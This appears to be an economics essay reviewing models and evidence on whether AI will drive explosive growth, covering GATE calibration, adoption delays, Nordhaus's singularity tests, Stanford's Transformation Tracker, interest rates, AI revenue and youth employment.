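In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, Coey (2026) attributes the gap between economists' and AI optimists' forecasts largely to weak links, which economists see as a serious constraint on growth. Bayesian Investor accepts that weak links exist but thinks people will soon stop being the weak links. Bayesian Investor expects general-purpose robots to match a typical worker around the end of this decade and growth to reach at least 30% by 2040, after which shortages of things like energy would limit growth instead.

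On this view, Jones and Tonetti wrongly extend a trend from before AI could learn many kinds of task. Their data end in 2017 for most industries and in 2023 for private business as a whole, so the data barely cover current AI. Bayesian Investor cites the evaluator METR's finding that AI can complete increasingly long tasks, and expects similar progress in physical work.

The model itself shows how much faster automation would have to be. When labour's share of income is steady, growth in output per person is roughly

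worker improvement + automation rate / (1 − σ).

With σ at 0.3 and workers improving by 0.5% a year, growth of 30% requires firms to automate about a fifth of the remaining human tasks every year. The computer industry, the fastest in Jones and Tonetti's data, automated about 4% a year. For machines to do 99% of all tasks by the end of 2030, firms would have to automate about half of the remaining human tasks each year from now on.

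Jones and Tonetti come closest to answering this criticism with their faster simulation, which applies the computer industry's pace to the whole economy, including nursing and electrical work. Even then, income takes until about 2060 to become infinite. The simulation shows that they considered more than business as usual, but it doesn't address Bayesian Investor's expectation that AI will break the historical record by a wide margin.

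Jones's other argument is that impressive demonstrations often come long before widespread use. In 2005, self-driving cars completed a desert race organised by the US defence research agency DARPA, but more than twenty years later people still do most of the driving. In 2016, the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said hospitals should stop training radiologists, yet there are now more of them and they earn more, because reading scans is only part of the job. *Past Automation and Future*, Balsinde's summary of a talk by Jones and Tonetti, gives the delay before explosive growth as 75 years.

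These examples support expecting a delay, but they don't show how long it would be. Self-driving cars and scan readers were each built for one purpose, while Bayesian Investor's case rests on AI that can transfer what it learns to new tasks. The evidence for such transfer is much stronger for computer work than for physical work. METR's measurements cover computer tasks, so they can't show that robots will soon be able to rewire a house or calm a confused patient.

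AI companies' revenue gives some idea of how fast AI is taking over work. If AI work sells for at least a thirtieth of what people charge for the same work, OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenue is consistent with AI having taken over about 1% of human work or less, most of it in the past year. That is below the average of 1.7% a year that machines of all kinds have taken over since 1950. But if revenue grew fivefold again at similar prices, AI alone could exceed that rate within a year, and Jones and Tonetti's slower simulation would be out of date.

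## What do the mismatches imply for the models' parameters?

No single parameter change makes *GATE* match investment, revenue and productivity at once. Three changes together bring it much closer: investors expect to keep only a small part of AI's benefits, computing power is cheaper to expand, and firms start using AI for a task several years after it becomes able to do it. The amount of compute needed for full automation remains almost unknown.

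### The effect of each parameter

The table shows what raising each parameter does over the first few years if the others stay the same. "Indirect" means the parameter has an effect only by changing how much people invest.

| Parameter | Investment | AI revenue | Productivity | Change that fits the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute needed for full automation | Falls | Falls | Falls | Not yet known |
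| Compute range over which automation spreads | Rises early | Rises early | Rises early | Wider, with a very slow start |
| Ease of substitution between tasks | Rises | Rises | Rises | Lower for productivity, higher for investment |
| Adjustment-cost exponent | Falls | Unclear | Falls | Lower |
| Share of benefits that investors capture | Rises | Rises | Indirect | Lower |
| Belief that full automation is possible | Rises | Indirect | Indirect | Far below certainty, but rising |
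| Discount rate | Falls | Indirect | Indirect | Higher |
| Adoption delay | Falls | Falls | Falls | Longer than the model's zero |

The captured share, beliefs and the discount rate can explain why companies have invested less than the planner would, but not why the investment they did make has raised productivity so little.

### Running the model on actual computing power

Replacing the planner's choices with actual computing power gives a fairer test of how *GATE* turns compute into automation. At the default settings, the automated share stays at 10% until the largest training run is about 230 times as large as the largest run of early 2025. According to estimates collected by Cunningham and colleagues, training compute has grown four- to fivefold a year, and better algorithms have cut the compute needed for a given result by about two-thirds each year. Together, these trends multiply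 effective compute by 12–15 each year. At that pace, the largest run would cross the threshold in early 2027, or in the second half of 2027 with the model's own, slower rate of software progress.

Weak productivity growth up to late 2026 therefore doesn't contradict the default threshold. The model predicts much larger changes in the following years. Once past the threshold, AI would become able to do another 13–18% of all tasks each year. If firms used it for those tasks immediately and AI labour were plentiful, output would rise by roughly 30–45% in the first year.

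The growth of AI revenue fits the threshold less well. In the model, a fivefold rise in revenue in a year means AI was already taking over new tasks. The widest setting for the compute range, 80%, would let automation spread from the start of 2025. But with that setting, AI would have become able to do about another fifth of all tasks by late 2026, whereas developers' revenue suggests it has taken over 1% or less.

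A curve that starts early and rises very slowly at first would fit better than a flat line followed by a steep one. The equations allow any such curve. But a few data points near the bottom of the curve aren't enough to locate the top, so they can't be used to determine whether full automation requires 10^33 operations or 10^41.

### What would make the observed spending optimal?

A simplified version of the planner's problem shows how low investors' expected returns would have to be. Let p be the probability that full automation is possible, s the share of the benefits that investors capture, and V the value of having full automation a year earlier. Each tenfold increase in compute automates the same fraction of tasks, so the benefit rises with the logarithm of n, the computing power that investors buy:

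expected benefit = p × s × V × T × ln(n)

T is the number of years by which a 2.7-fold increase in compute brings automation forward. The cost rises more steeply, with the adjustment-cost exponent χ and a constant k:

cost = k × n^χ

Investors should keep buying until a little more compute adds as much to the cost as to the benefit. Buying 1% more adds 1% of p × s × V × T to the benefit and raises the cost by χ%, which gives

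best spending = p × s × V × T / χ.

The planner is certain of full automation and counts all the benefits, so p and s are both 1. With χ at 4, spending of $25 trillion implies that V × T is $100 trillion. If V is the $50 trillion a year that workers earn worldwide, T is two years.

The five big technology companies spent about $412 billion in calendar 2025. For that to be the best choice, p × s must be

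4 × 0.412 / 100 = 1.6%.

The next table repeats the calculation for other exponents.

| Adjustment-cost exponent (χ) | Best spending if p × s = 1 | p × s that makes $412 billion optimal |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | $50 trillion | 0.8% |
| 3 | $33 trillion | 1.2% |
| 4 | $25 trillion | 1.6% |
| 5 | $20 trillion | 2.1% |

The exponent has little effect compared with the 60-fold gap. The exponent would have to be about 240 to explain the gap without lower expected returns.

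Actual chip purchases suggest an exponent lower than 4, which makes the companies' restraint harder to explain. In a recent year, companies bought almost twice as much computing power as they already had. Buying twice the existing stock would cost 39 times the ordinary price with an exponent of 4, but three times with an exponent of 2, and companies paid far less than 39 times the ordinary price.

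The simplified problem leaves out the chips that companies already own and assumes that these companies spend nothing on research. Including the existing chips and using the full cost equation from *GATE* raises p × s only from 1.6% to 1.7%. The result depends more on how the benefit grows with the number of chips. If each extra chip were worth as much as the one before, p × s would be 4.6%.

Spending reveals only the product of p and s, so a 50% chance of full automation with a 3% share of the benefits fits as well as a 3% chance with a 50% share. Separating them requires other evidence, and there is some for s, the captured share. Cunningham and colleagues cite experiments in which people said how much money they would accept to give up AI chatbots. The answers imply that users gain substantially more than developers earn. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* reports that the cost of a given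 level of AI performance has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023, so customers soon get most of the benefit of each advance. But this evidence concerns today's products, and a company that automated most work might keep a larger share.

A higher discount rate helps less than it seems. The planner's discounting and the falling value of extra consumption together give a required return of

5% + 1.45 × growth in consumption per person,

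or about 8% when consumption grows by 2% a year. Wachter and Wachter assume that investors in AI require 15%. Moving from 8% to 15% lowers the value of a benefit five years away by 27%, and of one 20 years away by 72%. It could explain the whole gap only if the benefits were about 65 years away.

### Why did spending double?

Lower expected returns can match the level of investment in 2025 but not its growth. In the formula for best spending, the number of dollars invested can stay the same even as chips become cheaper and more plentiful every year. If p × s had stayed at 1.6%, the companies would have spent about $412 billion again in 2026, but they are on course to spend about $795 billion. The full cost equation gives almost the same figure as the formula. With the other values unchanged, p × s must have risen to 3.2%, and it must reach 4.4% in 2027 if the forecast of $1,090 billion is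 right.

Investors may well have grown gradually more optimistic as AI improved and sales grew, but the uncertainty option in *GATE* can't reproduce this. Its planner rules out a supposed maximum only when the automated share passes it. In the run with even odds between a 30% maximum and full automation, the planner's belief in full automation stays at 50% until AI can do more than 30% of tasks, then jumps to 100%. A better rule would let investors learn from sales, test results and the performance of each new AI model.

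Spending could also double without a change in beliefs if chips kept their value as they became more common. Under the model's cost equation, companies that bought the same multiple of their existing stock each year would increase their spending by about 80% a year. The doubling is therefore evidence of rising expectations, returns that diminish more slowly than the model assumes, or both.

In the climate model in *AI worsens climate change, integrated assessment shows*, the best share of output to invest in AI falls over time if AI only speeds up innovation, because ideas become harder to find. If AI only automates tasks, that share generally rises as the effects of automation build up. With both effects, it falls at first and rises later. The actual share has risen every year since 2023, which looks more like automation, although companies that started out investing too little would also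 have raised it.

### Do stronger bottlenecks solve the problem?

Making tasks harder to substitute for one another brings the model closer to measured productivity. At the default setting, unlimited AI labour on 1% of tasks raises output by 1.7% if workers move to the remaining tasks. At the strongest bottleneck Epoch AI allows (an elasticity of substitution of about 0.17), the gain is 0.8%.

The same change makes the investment harder to justify. In Wachter and Wachter's model, current spending pays off only if AI adds about 5% to GDP. To do that, AI would have to take over about 3% of tasks at the default elasticity, but 6% with the strongest bottleneck. If bottlenecks explain the small productivity gains, we also need to explain why companies are spending hundreds of billions of dollars on a technology that would raise output so much less.

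Bottlenecks can't explain how widespread automation could produce almost no growth. If AI took over 30% of tasks and displaced workers moved to the others, output would rise by 32% even with bottlenecks at their strongest setting, compared with 80% at the default.

### The case for an adoption equation

*GATE* puts AI to work on each task as soon as AI can do it, which is one of the criticisms that Potlogea and Ho report. Adding a delay would take a single equation:

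yearly rise in tasks AI does = (tasks AI can do − tasks AI does) / D

Suppose that AI became able to do another 5% of all tasks at the start of 2025. If the adoption time, D, is 10 years, AI would be doing only another 0.9% of all tasks two years later, which is small enough to fit both the revenue and productivity data.

Slow adoption also makes investment less attractive. If investors require a yearly return r, gradual adoption multiplies the value of a lasting benefit by

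1 / (1 + r × D).

With a required return of 15% and an adoption time of ten years, 40% of the value remains. The planner's best spending would fall from $25 trillion to $10 trillion, so slow adoption explains far more of the productivity mismatch than of the investment mismatch. But slow adoption makes the other assumptions easier to believe, because it raises the required value of p × s from 1.6% to 4.1%, which could be a 40% chance of full automation and a 10% share of the benefits.

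No parameter now in the model has the same effect. Raising the compute requirement would lower early productivity gains, but only by assuming that AI can't yet do the work. Adjustment costs limit how fast companies can install chips, but not how fast their customers learn to use AI. The labour option stops workers from changing tasks, but still allows AI to start doing tasks immediately.

Computing capacity should also soon be large enough for adoption to matter. Epoch AI estimates that the memory chips shipped through 2027 could run 33–171 million advanced AI agents at once. If each worked around the clock at one person's pace, they could supply 4–20% of the hours that the world's 3.6 billion workers provide at 40 hours a week. Whether they do depends on how well they perform and how many firms have work ready for them.

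Surveys give some support to the idea that AI use is broad but shallow. In a poll of 1,106 employed American adults by Epoch AI and Ipsos, one in five said that AI now does work they used to give to a colleague or contractor. This is compatible with a small effect on output if each person hands over only a few tasks.

However, small gains from capable models could mean either that firms are slow to adopt AI or that AI can do few of their tasks. If AI can do 5% of tasks and the adoption time is ten years, the result today is nearly the same as if AI can do 0.9% of tasks and firms adopt it immediately. The forecasts differ greatly, because in the slow-adoption case another 4.1% of tasks would move to AI even if the technology stopped improving. To tell the two cases apart, researchers have to measure what AI can do in real workplaces separately from what firms use it for.

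A constant D would also be too simple. Firms should adopt AI faster as it becomes cheaper and more reliable, while regulation or a serious accident could slow them down. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) cites work by Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman showing that gradual adoption of a powerful technology may be best for society when its harms are uncertain. A planner who took those harms into account would choose a slower path than GATE's, even if firms saw the benefits.

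### Which parameters can existing data determine?

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* gives the most detailed account of the missing data, at least for the research loop. The condition for a self-sustaining acceleration in AI is

return to research × effect of AI capability on research × effect of better algorithms on capability > 1.

The table shows how much evidence Cunningham and colleagues found for these terms and for two that connect AI to the wider economy.

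| Quantity | Existing evidence | Data they ask for |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of compute and algorithms on capability | About 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index per tenfold increase in compute | Estimates for training runs of different sizes |
| Growth in algorithmic efficiency | Threefold to tenfold a year | Training compute of models since 2024 |
| Growth in research effort | About threefold a year for staff and chips | Spending on staff, experiments and AI used in research |
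| Effect of capability on research | Almost none | Randomised trials of better models |
| Effect of capability on economic output | Little direct evidence | Use of AI by task, linked to the output of firms |
| Share of value that developers capture | Revenue and a few estimates of users' gains | Repeated estimates over time |

They consider the first row the best measured, but its figure comes from the effect of compute. They assume that better algorithms have the same effect as more compute. Some evidence suggests that new algorithms help large training runs more than small ones, in which case the two effects could differ.

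The return to research is the log growth of algorithmic efficiency divided by the log growth of research effort. The central estimate uses threefold growth for both, so the return is 1, which gives the 15% threshold from the first section.

Other values in the published range change the result. The threshold falls to about 7% if efficiency grows tenfold a year, the highest estimate in the table. That is below the 9% that Cunningham and colleagues calculate from engineers' reports, so the same evidence would imply that a self-sustaining acceleration had begun. The threshold rises to 23% if efficiency grows threefold a year and research effort grows fivefold instead of threefold. Cunningham and colleagues' conclusion that the loop is still too weak therefore depends on two growth rates that outsiders can't measure well. The 9% is probably too high, because it relies on engineers' own estimates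 of how much AI helps them.

The breakdown of research spending is a particular gap. In 2024, only about 10% of OpenAI's research compute went into final training runs and the rest into experiments. *GATE* does not distinguish between the two. Cunningham and colleagues found no data on how much developers spend running AI systems to do research.

Some of the missing information would be easy to collect. Ideally, developers would give research teams random amounts of staff and computing power and compare their progress. More simply, they could ask managers how much more progress their teams would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both. The answers would show whether a shortage of computing power would limit progress no matter how many AI researchers a company could run.

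The economic loops are further from being measured. Of the five extra elasticities they require, existing data give a reasonable value only for the effect of training compute on capability. The effects of data on capability, of experiments and AI labour on algorithms, and of capability on output have not been reliably estimated. Developers' revenue is a weak substitute for the last of these, because outside investors provide most of their budgets. Cunningham and colleagues therefore also ask how developers' financing costs change when their models improve. An answer would also help estimate p × s, because it would show how investors' expectations respond to technical progress.

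### Is this curve-fitting?

Potlogea and Ho warn that adding bottlenecks until the results look reasonable could amount to "forcing the model to produce a particular desired outcome", so they left their three additions switched off by default. The objection applies equally to an adoption time of ten years and a p × s of 4.1%, because both values come from the mismatches they are supposed to explain. A modeller with eight adjustable parameters could match almost any three data series.

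The usual remedy is to choose each parameter from one set of facts and test it on others. The 1.6% estimate of p × s has already failed such a test, because it was chosen to match investment in 2025 but implies no growth in 2026. Allowing a new value every year would restore the fit but make the model useless for forecasting. A rule that linked investors' expectations to AI sales in 2023–2025 could instead be used to make a prediction for 2026 and tested against the data.

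Economists can use chip prices to test adjustment costs without assuming anything about investors' beliefs. Additions to computing capacity grew about sixfold in 2023 and more slowly afterwards. If the adjustment-cost exponent is 4, the price companies paid per unit of computing power, after allowing for better chips, should have been far higher in the year when capacity expanded fastest relative to the existing stock.

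Interest rates can help test whether investors expect rapid growth. Under the planner's formula for required returns, consumption growth of 23% in one year would imply an interest rate of about 38%. In May 2026, 30-year inflation-protected American government bonds yielded 2.7%, so few investors can have been confident of such a boom in the near future. *GATE* doesn't calculate interest rates or wages, and Epoch AI suggests adding them because market prices reflect expectations long before output changes.

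Low interest rates are much weaker evidence against a modest probability of an imminent boom than against certainty that one is coming. In one of Wachter and Wachter's calculations, the possibility of further AI booms raises the safe interest rate by only about half a percentage point, but raises the extra return shareholders require by about three points.

The productivity figures need checking before anyone adjusts a model to fit them. Epoch AI estimates that official statistics have understated US GDP growth by about 0.3 percentage points because they miss most of the income that Nvidia generates in the United States. It estimates that the gap could reach two points by 2028. Nvidia earns this income by supplying the AI boom, so a modeller who treated the correction as a gain from using AI would set the adoption time too short.

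Data on individual firms could distinguish slow adoption from strong bottlenecks, which national figures can't. If slow adoption is the main obstacle, firms that already use AI for most of the work it can do should be much more productive than similar firms that don't. If bottlenecks are, even those firms should have gained little, because the tasks that still need people would limit their output.

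## Can early data tell fast automation from slow?

National productivity figures probably can't distinguish slow automation from the early years of fast automation until about 2029. Other indicators, especially the speed of research inside AI laboratories, could do so sooner, but they are harder to measure or to trace to AI.

### Why the two paths look alike

Suppose AI adds 0.5 percentage points to productivity growth every year on a steady path. On a doubling path, it adds 0.1 points in the first year, and that contribution doubles each year. Both paths start in 2024, and all figures in the table are in percentage points.

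| Year | Steady path, yearly contribution | Doubling path, yearly contribution | Steady path, total so far | Doubling path, total so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| 2025 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.3 |
| 2026 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 1.5 | 0.7 |
| 2027 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| 2028 | 0.5 | 1.6 | 2.5 | 3.1 |
| 2029 | 0.5 | 3.2 | 3.0 | 6.3 |
| 2030 | 0.5 | 6.4 | 3.5 | 12.7 |

The doubling path leads to a boom, but at first it looks weaker than the steady path. It overtakes the steady path in yearly growth in 2027 and in total gain in 2028.

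A single estimate of the total gain can't show whether the gain is accelerating. Furman's rough estimate that AI had added about 0.5 points in total by mid-2026 matches the doubling path, while the steady path would have added about 1.25 points by then. But a lower steady contribution of 0.2 points a year would also have added 0.5.

Full economic models produce the same pattern. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a working paper from the Anthropic Institute, simulates three paths for the US economy. By 2030, AI raises GDP by 1.6% in the modest scenario, 8.3% in the substantial one and 32% in the extreme one, with GDP in the extreme scenario growing by 15% a year by then. The paths diverge almost entirely after 2027. AI's effects on the labour market have been small so far, which Korinek, Jones and colleagues consider consistent with either a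 modest scenario or the very beginning of an extreme one.

Growth could be faster than in the extreme scenario. The model leaves out rapid progress in robotics and some of the feedback between research and automation, so it can't produce the explosive growth in Davidson and colleagues' simulation. Korinek and colleagues don't assign probabilities to their scenarios.

### How long would a faster trend take to stand out?

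Productivity growth varies from year to year for many reasons besides AI. Suppose the standard deviation of annual growth is 1.3 percentage points. This is a reasonable middle value, because the official figures for 2022 to 2025 have a standard deviation of about 2.0 points, or about 0.6 points without 2022, when productivity fell.

Averaging over several years reduces the effect of chance. The standard error of an average over n years is 1.3/√n, and economists usually want a change to be at least two standard errors before they take it seriously. The number of years this takes is

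n = (2 × 1.3 / rise in growth)².

This formula assumes that we know exactly how fast productivity would grow without AI. The last column of the table instead uses an estimate of that rate, based on the 13 years from 2007 to 2019.

| Rise in yearly growth | Years needed if the earlier rate is known | Years needed if it has to be estimated |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 points | 27 | Never |
| 1 point | 7 | 14 |
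| 3 points | Less than 1 | Less than 1 |

A rise of 0.5 points would never be detectable because the pre-AI average covers only 13 years and has a standard error of 0.36 points. The rise would have to exceed two standard errors, or 0.72 points, however many years of new data we collect. Only a longer pre-AI history would lower that threshold, but productivity growth may have changed for other reasons over a longer period.

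These waiting times depend heavily on how much growth varies from year to year. If the earlier growth rate is known, a rise of 0.5 points takes 16 years to stand out when growth varies by 1.0 point a year, and 64 years when it varies by 2.0 points. Even after the waiting times in the table, the rise would still go undetected about half the time. A four-in-five chance of detecting it requires about twice as many years.

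Productivity growth averaged 2.4% from 2023 to 2025, 0.9 points above the 2007–2019 rate. A three-year average has a standard error of 0.75 points, so the increase is only 1.2 standard errors and could easily be chance. Whether AI caused any of the increase is a separate question.

A single good year is worth very little as evidence. Brynjolfsson estimated growth of 2.7% for 2025. The odds that this gives in favour of a 3% trend over a 2% trend are

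exp((0.7² − 0.3²) / (2 × 1.3²)) = 1.13,

or about 1.1 to 1. (The 0.7 and 0.3 are the distances from 2.7% to each trend.) The latest official figure of 2.1% gives odds of about 1.3 to 1 the other way. The revision reversed the direction of the evidence, but there was hardly any evidence to begin with.

The same method shows that the steady and doubling paths would remain hard to tell apart through 2028. An economist who began with even odds and knew the growth rate without AI would typically give the true path odds of only 1.1 to 1 after seeing the data for 2024–2026. The odds would rise to 1.6 to 1 with data through 2028 and 14 to 1 with data through 2029.

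Very rapid growth is easy to detect. *GATE* projects 23% growth for 2027, which is about 21 points above the current rate. That gap is 16 times the usual yearly variation, so one year of data would show whether the growth had happened. Productivity data can therefore provide strong evidence against models that predict a boom by now, but little against models that predict one a few years away.

### Nordhaus's tests

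If AI transformed the economy, it would change more than productivity. Nordhaus (2021), in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, proposed looking at several of these changes at once. A singularity here means growth that rises above 20% a year because of computers and AI.

The theory behind the tests assumes that machines that process information improve quickly while the supply of labour grows slowly. If the elasticity of substitution between these machines and labour is above 1, firms shift towards the machines, capital's share of income approaches 100%, and growth keeps accelerating. If it is below 1, growth eventually slows to the pace set by labour. Nordhaus simulated an economy with constant labour, an elasticity of 1.25 and capital that becomes 10% more effective each year, and found that growth took off only after about 70 years.

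The table lists the six tests and the results Nordhaus got from data up to about 2015. The last column shows what the Transformation Tracker, a Stanford project, later did with each test.

| Sign of an approaching singularity | Nordhaus's result | Stanford's decision |
|---|---|---|
| Capital easily replaces labour (elasticity above 1) | Ambiguous | Dropped, because up-to-date estimates are hard to produce |
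| Productivity growth is rising | Negative | Kept |
| Capital's share of income is rising | Positive | Kept |
| Capital is growing ever faster relative to output | Negative | Dropped, because the ratio could move either way |
| Information capital is a rising share of all capital | Positive | Kept |
| Official statistics miss more and more productivity growth | Negative | Dropped, because regular estimates don't exist |

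Overcoming Bias' *Failed Singularity Model* counts four of the six predictions as rejected, though Nordhaus considered the evidence on the elasticity ambiguous. For the two positive tests, Nordhaus extended the existing trends in a straight line and found that both would take about a century or longer to reach the level at which growth takes off in the simulation. The working-paper version, Nordhaus (2015), had already concluded that "the Singularity is not near".

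We can update one of these extrapolations. In the simulation, growth passes 20% when capital's share reaches about 80%, and that share was rising by about 0.47 percentage points a year. Labour received 53.0% of US business output in the third quarter of 2026, leaving 47% for capital. At the old rate, capital's share would reach 80% in about 70 years.

This is a reasonable way to check whether existing trends lead to a singularity soon, but it can't detect a change in trend that hasn't begun. A straight line fitted to the early decades of the simulation would predict a later take-off than the simulation produces, because the share rises faster as growth accelerates. AI that learns new kinds of work could also make capital a better substitute for labour than it was before 2015.

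### Stanford's Transformation Tracker

The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Transformation Tracker* (2026) follows 12 indicators for the United States. It keeps three kinds of evidence from Nordhaus and adds output growth, real interest rates and energy use. It also traces each dollar spent on a product down the supply chain to measure how much goes to the owners of capital. If machines could build more machines without people, almost all the money spent on electronics would go to capital.

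The lab drops Nordhaus's test of the capital-output ratio because the ratio could rise at first and fall later. Companies may accumulate a lot of AI hardware before they automate enough to raise output much. Once automation is widespread, each unit of capital should produce more.

For each indicator, researchers at the lab follow the same steps:

- They fit a straight trend to the data from before 2020, usually starting in 1997, and measure how much the indicator varies around it and how long the deviations last.
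- They simulate many possible histories after 2019. In these, the indicator varies as before around the level that the trend had reached in 2010, but the trend itself does not continue.
- They compare the average of the latest year of actual data with the simulated values. A result above 95% of them counts as strong evidence of transformation, and one between the 80th and 95th percentiles counts as mild. Results in the bottom 20% count as contradictory, and the rest are neutral.

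On 1 July 2026, two indicators showed strong evidence, four showed mild evidence and six were neutral.

| Reading | Indicators |
|---|---|
| Strong | Capital's share of income; software and research as a share of private business capital |
| Mild | Real interest rates; computing's share of business equipment; software as a share of software and research; electricity generation |
| Neutral | Output growth; TFP growth; labour productivity growth; primary energy use; capital's share along the supply chain, in electronics and in the highest sector |

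Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators* (2026) reports two strong, three mild and seven neutral readings for May, and the lab found no decisive evidence of transformation. Real interest rates are the one reading that changed from *Takeoff Tracker*, an earlier version of the project, where they were still neutral.

Some readings would be mild or strong by chance. If nothing had changed since 2010, about 20% of the indicators, or two or three of the 12, should be above the 80th percentile. Six are, but the indicators aren't independent. For example, two of the six involve software's place in the capital stock, and a rise in software spending could raise both.

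The choice of indicators also matters more than the total. All three direct measures of growth are neutral, and the two strong readings continue trends that began long before ChatGPT.

### Is a rising capital share specific to AI?

Under the Tracker's rules, an old trend can count as strong evidence. Suppose capital's share had risen by 0.3 points a year since 1997, with a typical variation of one point around the trend, and AI had no effect. By 2026 the share would be 4.8 points above its 2010 level. The threshold for strong evidence would be only about 1.6 points above that level, and the share would have passed it around 2016.

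The Stanford Digital Economy Lab chose this rule deliberately. It counts a persistent trend as evidence, and it wants indicators that had been falling to recover before they count in favour of transformation. The rule makes sense for testing whether the economy has kept moving in a direction that would eventually lead to explosive growth, but it does not show that AI is responsible or that the movement has become faster.

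The rise in capital's share of income already passed Nordhaus's test in data from before modern AI. Nordhaus noted that some analysts attributed much of this rise to housing or measurement errors. Prices have also risen faster than wages recently, which lowers labour's share without any automation.

The supply-chain measure, capital's share of electronics spending, is more specific to a fast-automation model because AI and robots that could reproduce themselves would raise it. It has been flat or slightly falling. Capital's share of all income would become better evidence if it rose faster than its old trend, especially if the share accelerated most in industries that use AI for most of the work it can do.

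### What do interest rates show?

Bond prices depend on what investors expect over the next 10 or 30 years, so they could reveal fast automation long before it reaches the productivity statistics. *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, 2023) argues that real interest rates should rise if investors expect explosive growth. People who expect to be much richer have less reason to save, so borrowers must offer them a higher return. People who expect AI to cause human extinction also have little reason to save, so that expectation should raise rates too.

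The paper supports this with data on inflation-linked bonds in the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada, where high long-term real rates tended to come before faster GDP growth. It also uses surveys of inflation expectations from 89 countries. In an earlier online post, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish noted that 30- to 50-year real rates were low and concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely within that time or markets were badly underestimating it.

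The size of the rise depends on how likely investors think explosive growth or extinction is. Let p be the probability that one of them occurs before a bond matures in T years. Even if a payment in that case were worth nothing to investors today, the bond would lose only a fraction p of its value. If their other expectations don't change, the most its yearly yield can rise is about

(1 / (1 − p))^(1/T) − 1.

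| Probability of explosive growth or extinction | Largest rise, 10-year bond | Largest rise, 30-year bond |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.1 points | 0.4 points |
| 50% | 7.2 points | 2.3 points |

A 10% chance within 30 years would therefore be almost impossible to detect among the other things that move interest rates. A 50% chance within ten years could raise rates by several percentage points, and no increase that large has occurred.

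Christensen and Rudebusch (2026), in *Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r*?*, report that many estimates of the natural rate of interest (the short-term real rate that would prevail once temporary shocks had passed) have risen by about one percentage point since 2020. A 10% chance of explosive growth within ten years could produce an increase of at most about one point.

But the timing of the increase does not suggest that AI caused it. Christensen and Rudebusch used the prices of inflation-linked government bonds to make daily estimates of the short-term real rate that investors expected five to ten years ahead. They added up the changes in the three days around each major AI release. If optimism about AI had raised the natural rate, much of the increase should have occurred on those days. Instead, the four estimates fell by a total of 0.23 to 0.35 percentage points.

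News about government deficits accounted for about a fifth of the increase, and news about monetary policy accounted for none of it. The researchers call the increase a puzzle and say they may have chosen the wrong dates. Investors may also learn about AI gradually, by using it or from company results, and this method would miss that.

*Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2026) found a similar pattern around 30 model releases by Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI between November 2022 and December 2025. Yields on long-term US government bonds fell by more than 0.1 percentage points at some maturities and stayed lower for about six weeks. The researchers classed releases as good or bad news about AI progress by whether forecasters on the website Metaculus moved their expected date for general AI earlier or later. The declines were concentrated around the good news.

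Under the simplest theory, this would mean that each release lowered expected consumption growth by about 0.05 points a year, or lowered the yearly probability of an extreme outcome by about 0.1 points. It would be strange for good news about AI progress to have either effect on average. Andrews and Farboodi also discuss explanations in which expected growth rises but yields still fall:

- AI may benefit people who own shares more than the people whose saving determines the price of safe bonds.
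- Wealthy households may save a large part of their gains and put some of it into safe bonds.
- Faster growth may improve the government's finances and make its bonds safer.

Caleb Maresca, an economist at New York University, has obtained opposite results for interest rates from two models. In the first (Maresca, 2025), the prospect of transformative AI could push rates up well before the technology arrives, because people compete to accumulate wealth for the strategic advantage it will give them. In the second, the safe interest rate falls to nearly zero while growth rises from 2% to 11%, according to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026). The extra return that investors require on shares rises from 6% to more than 20%.

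Decker (2025), in *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?*, gives another reason why rates could fall. If AI creates much better products, a dollar may buy more satisfaction in the future than it does today, which would encourage people to save.

Policymakers also disagree. Christensen and Rudebusch quote Federal Reserve Governor Michael Barr, who expects AI to raise the natural rate of interest because companies will want more capital and households will save less. They contrast his view with that of Fed chair Kevin Warsh, who thinks AI will hold down inflation, which would allow lower interest rates for some time.

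Interest rates would be strong early evidence if economists agreed on which way fast automation would move them. At present, large deficits could raise rates and good news about AI could lower them, so the Tracker's change from neutral to mild evidence helps little. Interest rates are most useful as evidence against the claim that most investors confidently expect explosive growth within a few years.

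### Investment, revenue and jobs

AI investment responds early, but it reflects managers' expectations and competition between companies. Spending of about $1,090 billion in 2027 would therefore be consistent with either a coming boom or a costly mistake. A sharp fall in spending would be more informative, although a shortage of finance could also cause one.

Revenue is better evidence because customers are paying for work that AI does now. Annual sales by OpenAI and Anthropic are about $124 billion when counted at the prices customers pay. A year later, sales would be $620 billion if they grew fivefold again, or $186 billion if they grew 50%.

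These two outcomes differ by a factor of more than three after one year. The choice of accounting method changed OpenAI's figure by a factor of 1.4, so even a measurement error that large would not hide the difference. By comparison, the gap between the steady and doubling productivity paths in 2027 is 0.3 points, less than a quarter of the usual yearly variation.

Revenue can still mislead, since it also depends on a few large customers and on price cuts.

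Automation may be visible in employment data for particular occupations before it affects the national averages. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab uses payroll records from 25,000 American firms, which employed 4.6 million workers with known occupations in November 2022. Among people aged 22 to 25, employment in the occupations most exposed to AI has since fallen by 3.8% a year, while employment in the least exposed has grown by 2.0% a year. By April 2026 the gap between the two groups had reached about 18%.

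Across all ages the difference is small, with growth of 1.1% a year in the most exposed occupations and 2.0% in the least exposed. Young workers' losses were larger in occupations where people tend to hand whole tasks to AI, and showed no clear relationship with its use as an assistant. We would expect this pattern if AI were replacing junior staff.

Other studies cited by the lab make that conclusion less certain. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard found the same age pattern in Denmark, but it was unrelated to whether employers encouraged AI use. Peter Lambert and Yannick Schindler found that exposure to remote work could explain the decline in junior hiring. People aged 22 to 25 were only 7.4% of workers in the Stanford sample, so even a large effect on them would hardly change national output.

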